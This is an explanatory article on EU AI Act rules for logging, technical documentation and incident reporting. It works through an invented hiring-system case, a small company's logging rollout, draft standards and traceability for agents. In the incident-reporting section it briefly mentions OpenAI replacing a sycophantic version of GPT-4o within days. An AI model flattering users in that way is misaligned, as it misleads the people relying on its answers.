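The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must contain. Providers must describe the system's purpose, version, architecture and main design choices, and the computing resources they used. They must explain where the training data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it. They must also report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used, and include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

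These requirements would have helped the hypothetical lender because they cover data cleaning. However, Annex IV requires a general description of each dataset, not a digest, so the files can change while the description stays the same.

Providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring, check their own compliance. Only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. As a result, an authority's request might be the first time anyone outside the company reads a hiring system's technical documentation.

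Under the EU's logging rule (*Article 12*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article lists mandatory entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

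For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events to log for the three purposes. Article 12 does not expressly require tamper-evident logs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a list of compliance checks, but that check comes from an auditing manual.

### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act and postponed its main duties. Guides written before July 2026 give earlier dates for these duties.

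| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and logs for Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation and logs for Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Explanations for people affected by a decision (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

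Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

The last two duties in the table already formally apply, but they may have little effect before December 2027 because they concern high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) criticises the order of the dates, in which people gained a right to an explanation in August 2026 but providers do not yet have to keep the records that could support one.

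Systems released before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new copies of these systems. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 and sell it for years without the required logs, as long as it made no significant change to the design. Few AI companies leave a product unchanged for that long, so the likely dispute is over whether replacing the system's language model counts as significant.

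### Logs for a system that ranks job applicants

Hiring is a good test of the logging rule because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job without anyone noticing. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied an AI hiring system with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They divide the process into five stages. Software extracts facts from each CV, turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how well they match, and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides.

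If a retailer used a system like this for store managers, the provider and the retailer could log the events in the table. Each event serves at least one of the purposes in Article 12, though the Act does not prescribe this list.

| Event to log | How it helps to detect a harmful decision | Who reads it | Limits from data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model, instructions and other software | Shows whether results changed after an update | Provider | Few, since it contains no applicant data |
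| Job description and ranking criteria | Reveals a criterion that excludes people unfairly | Provider, retailer | Few |
| Facts extracted from each CV, and any errors | Reveals applicants scored on wrong or missing facts | Retailer; provider when investigating a fault | Store only the facts needed; CVs can reveal health or religion |
| Score, rank and cut-off | Lets an analyst compare groups and reconstruct a rejection | Retailer's compliance staff | Restrict access, set a deletion date, answer applicants' requests for their data |
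| Recruiter's name, time spent and changes to the ranking | Shows whether a person really reviewed the result | Manager responsible for oversight | Tell recruiters about the log; do not reuse it freely to judge their work |
| Final decision and any complaint | Connects an error to the person it harmed | Retailer | Delete when no longer needed |

In this invented case, 500 women and 500 men apply, and the system shortlists 100 people. In an earlier round with similar applicants, 49 of the 100 people shortlisted were women, but this time only 36 are. If sex were unrelated to the ranking, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about four times in 1,000, so the retailer asks the provider to investigate.

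The scores show only that many women ranked low. The log of extracted facts shows that the system recorded no work experience for 70 applicants, 58 of them women. Their CVs began with a period of parental leave, and after a recent update, the CV-reading software had treated that leave as their whole career. The scoring model had worked properly, but its input was false. As a test, the provider runs the same 1,000 CVs through the old CV-reading software, changing nothing else, and the new shortlist has 48 women.

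Without the extracted facts, the provider would probably have blamed the scoring model and spent weeks adjusting it. The provider can also use the version log to identify every other customer whose applicants went through the faulty software.

The retailer has to be able to show that people supervised the system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as evidence. It recommends recording the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what should make them step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Review times are also useful. A recruiter who approved all 100 shortlisted people in four minutes spent an average of 2.4 seconds on each and can hardly have checked the ranking.

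### What data protection law restricts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Logging a full copy of every CV would help the retailer investigate errors, but it would also create a second copy of applicants' addresses, career histories and health details that could be stolen. The retailer can instead log a reference to each CV and store the document separately under stricter access rules. But once the retailer deletes the CV, nobody can fully reconstruct the ranking.

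Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An applicant who learns of a pattern of discrimination a year later may find that the evidence is gone. Deployers must also tell applicants that they use the system, which gives applicants a reason to ask questions sooner.

Checking for bias requires data about the groups an applicant belongs to. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnicity, health and religion are among the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. In July 2026 the European Union widened an exception for bias checks, which had covered only providers of high-risk systems. Deployers, including the retailer, may now use special categories too, if:

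- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- they replace names with codes and restrict and document access
- they do not let other parties have the data
- they delete it once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its storage period ends.

The ban on sharing protects applicants, but it can make a fault harder to fix. The retailer may hold data showing bias against disabled applicants, while only the provider can repair the software. The retailer could send the provider totals for each group, but these might reveal a problem without showing which CVs caused it.

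### Investigating a serious incident

Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates against women could count.

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the limit is ten days if someone may have died, and two days for widespread infringements or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

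A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider immediately, then the authorities. According to the law firm Freshfields, the deployer takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

The provider then has to investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the later analysis. This rule matters because companies tend to repair faults quickly, as OpenAI did when it replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. The hiring provider would have to save the faulty CV-reading software before repairing it. If another company owns the language model it uses, that company might change or retire the model before the investigation ends.

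The 15-day limit runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so it may never begin to run for a company that never compares its rankings by sex. The deployer's duty to monitor the system is supposed to prevent this. In September 2025, the European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

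### A small company installs Langfuse

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows a company as it prepared for these rules. The company makes AI products for training and supporting industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not high-risk, but its managers wanted to be ready in case future ones were. Jarvers, one of the two researchers, was also the company's AI governance officer, and so had unusual access but also a stake in the project's success.

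In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes rating 14 requirements from the Act by effort and likely benefit. They rated logging high on both, because they already wanted a way to investigate customers' complaints.

Two developers then installed Langfuse, the open-source tracing platform, on the company's own cloud servers. It recorded the language model calls in the company's AI workflows, along with their speed, cost and errors. It covered the development, test and live versions of the product.

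The work took about 32 person-hours over two days. On the first day, the developers had trouble hosting the software themselves. The chief technology officer gave them one more day, because a longer delay could have made the company miss an important customer delivery. They finished in time. If the problem had taken a third day to solve, the customer's deadline would probably have come first, even though the whole team wanted the tool.

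Engineers soon found the logs useful. Customers' descriptions of errors had often been incomplete, and one engineer said the logs now let the team trace exactly what happened.

The remaining gap was that Langfuse recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare this with the requirement in Article 12 to identify the people who verified a result. That requirement covers only remote biometric identification, so the company might not have to meet it even if it sold another kind of high-risk product. The gap would still be serious for a hiring system, because nobody could tell which recruiter had approved a ranking. To close it, the company would have to change how users log in and what the system stores about them, which could conflict with their privacy.

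The team was much less enthusiastic about technical documentation. The governance officer spent about eight hours interviewing three developers and drawing diagrams of the software's structure. The developers said the documentation had negligible benefit beyond compliance, and they worried about keeping the diagrams up to date. They were also waiting for a simplified form that the Commission is supposed to produce for small companies. The July 2026 amendment extends that form to somewhat larger firms and requires outside assessors to accept it.

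After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. This finding comes from one company that had volunteered to prepare and already held two certificates for its management systems, so a less willing company would probably find the work harder. It still suggests that developers will maintain logs they use in their own work, while documentation written only for an inspector may soon be out of date.

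### The two draft standards

Technical standards give companies more detailed instructions. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally listed for the AI Act, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to show in another way that it meets the requirements.

Standards bodies are writing two standards on logging, one international and one European. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* summarises the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The standard covers what a logging system should be able to do and includes an information model, a common structure for log entries. Companies are meant to use the standard with a risk management system. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, sets out terms, requirements and guidance for organisations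 that put AI systems on the market in any sector.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation for the European standard. The European standard includes an annex that matches its own clauses to the articles of the Act, which allows the presumption of compliance.

Neither document was final in June 2026.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
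|---|---|---|
| Subject | Logging in AI systems generally | Logging under the AI Act |
| Latest stage | Final draft | Enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote |
| Forecast European publication | 14 June 2027 | 30 May 2027 |

The website of the German standards body DIN also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft (*Artificial intelligence*). The forecast publication date for the European version comes from the entry for an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

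If prEN 18229-1 comes out on time, companies will have about six months to apply it before December 2027. It may come out later, since the draft entered its enquiry stage in May 2026, more than 15 months after the planned date of February 2025. The Commission would also have to list the finished standard before companies could benefit from the presumption of conformity.

### Traceability when the system is an agent

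Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, but the Act does not define traceability. It also has no logging rules specifically for agents. The July 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the kinds of system that outside assessors are qualified to examine. The Act still covers an agent that ranks job applicants, because its definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy. But it does not specify which of the agent's steps the provider must record.

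Mahale argues that this leaves a basic question open, because an ordinary list of steps may not show which one caused the decision. In a simplified version of Mahale's example, an agent first does something irrelevant, such as checking the date. It then looks up an applicant's work history, which comes back as good (1) or bad (0) with equal probability. Finally, it writes a recommendation, which agrees with the lookup 90% of the time. The applicant's score is the average of the lookup and the recommendation.

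In the recorded run, both were 1, so the score was 1. An investigator reruns one step many times, lets the agent continue from there, and calculates the average change in the score.

| Step rerun | Change if later steps make new random choices | Change if later steps repeat their original random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the date | −0.50 | 0 |
| Looking up the work history | −0.50 | −0.50 |

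In the middle column, the irrelevant step looks as important as the lookup because rerunning that step also makes the agent repeat the lookup, with a new random result, which lowers the average score to 0.50. The right-hand column avoids this mistake, but the investigator can calculate it only if the log includes the random values behind each later choice, which ordinary traces seldom record.

Even this method can fail when the recommendation contradicts the lookup, which happens in about one run in ten. With the same random choice, the recommendation will contradict a new lookup too, so the score is always 0.50 and the lookup appears to have no effect. Mahale therefore wants the record to include the random values so that a reader can recognise such cases.

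The argument shows that a log can satisfy a general duty to record events and still contain too little information to explain a decision. However, the example is artificial, and Mahale has published but not yet carried out a plan to test the question on a real system. Exact reruns are also hard in practice, because a language model's output can depend on which other requests the server handles at the same time. A hiring company that rents its model can't control those requests.

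Defenders of the Act's general wording can argue that such detail belongs in standards. A list fixed in 2024 might have suited simple scoring models but left out tool calls and permissions. Under ISO/IEC 24970, a provider would start from its risk assessment and log the events that reveal each risk. If the hiring provider had identified misread career breaks as a risk, it would have logged the extracted facts. A provider whose agent can send rejection letters would log each letter and who authorised it.

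This is a reasonable way to write rules for a technology that changes quickly, and it keeps companies from storing personal data they don't need. Its weakness is that the provider assesses the risks. A company tends not to log the signs of a risk it has overlooked, which is when an investigator most needs a log. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring a few entries for every agent, such as tool calls, results, permissions and human approvals, whatever the risk assessment concludes.

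### Documentation of general-purpose models

The hiring provider may know very little about the language model it rents. Separate rules cover the makers of general-purpose models, which customers can use for many different tasks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the July 2026 delay did not affect them. Makers of models that were already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply.

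| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power, energy use | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Abilities, limits, technical requirements, general information about the data | Those companies |
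| Summary of the training content | Main sources of data | Everyone |

Annex XI, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, also requires documentation of the main design choices and the reasons for them. Anthropic's public card for Mythos 5 omits the number of parameters, but the AI Office could request that number for a model on the EU market.

Makers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", also have to document their evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Marin 32B is below this threshold. Developers of free and open-source models below the threshold do not have to prepare the first two documents if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, but they still have to publish the summary.

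Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential, so neither the hiring provider nor the retailer receives the fullest document. Punzi and colleagues warn that the hiring provider can then struggle to gather evidence that its own system complies. For example, the provider may need to know whether the model's maker tested how the model treats CVs with foreign names, and the Annex XII document might not cover this.

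The Act tries to fill this gap with contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The July 2026 amendment made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine, but the duty starts only in December 2027 for hiring systems. A small hiring company will have little power to negotiate with one of the largest AI developers. The developer can also forbid high-risk uses in its terms, and the hiring company would then have to find another model.
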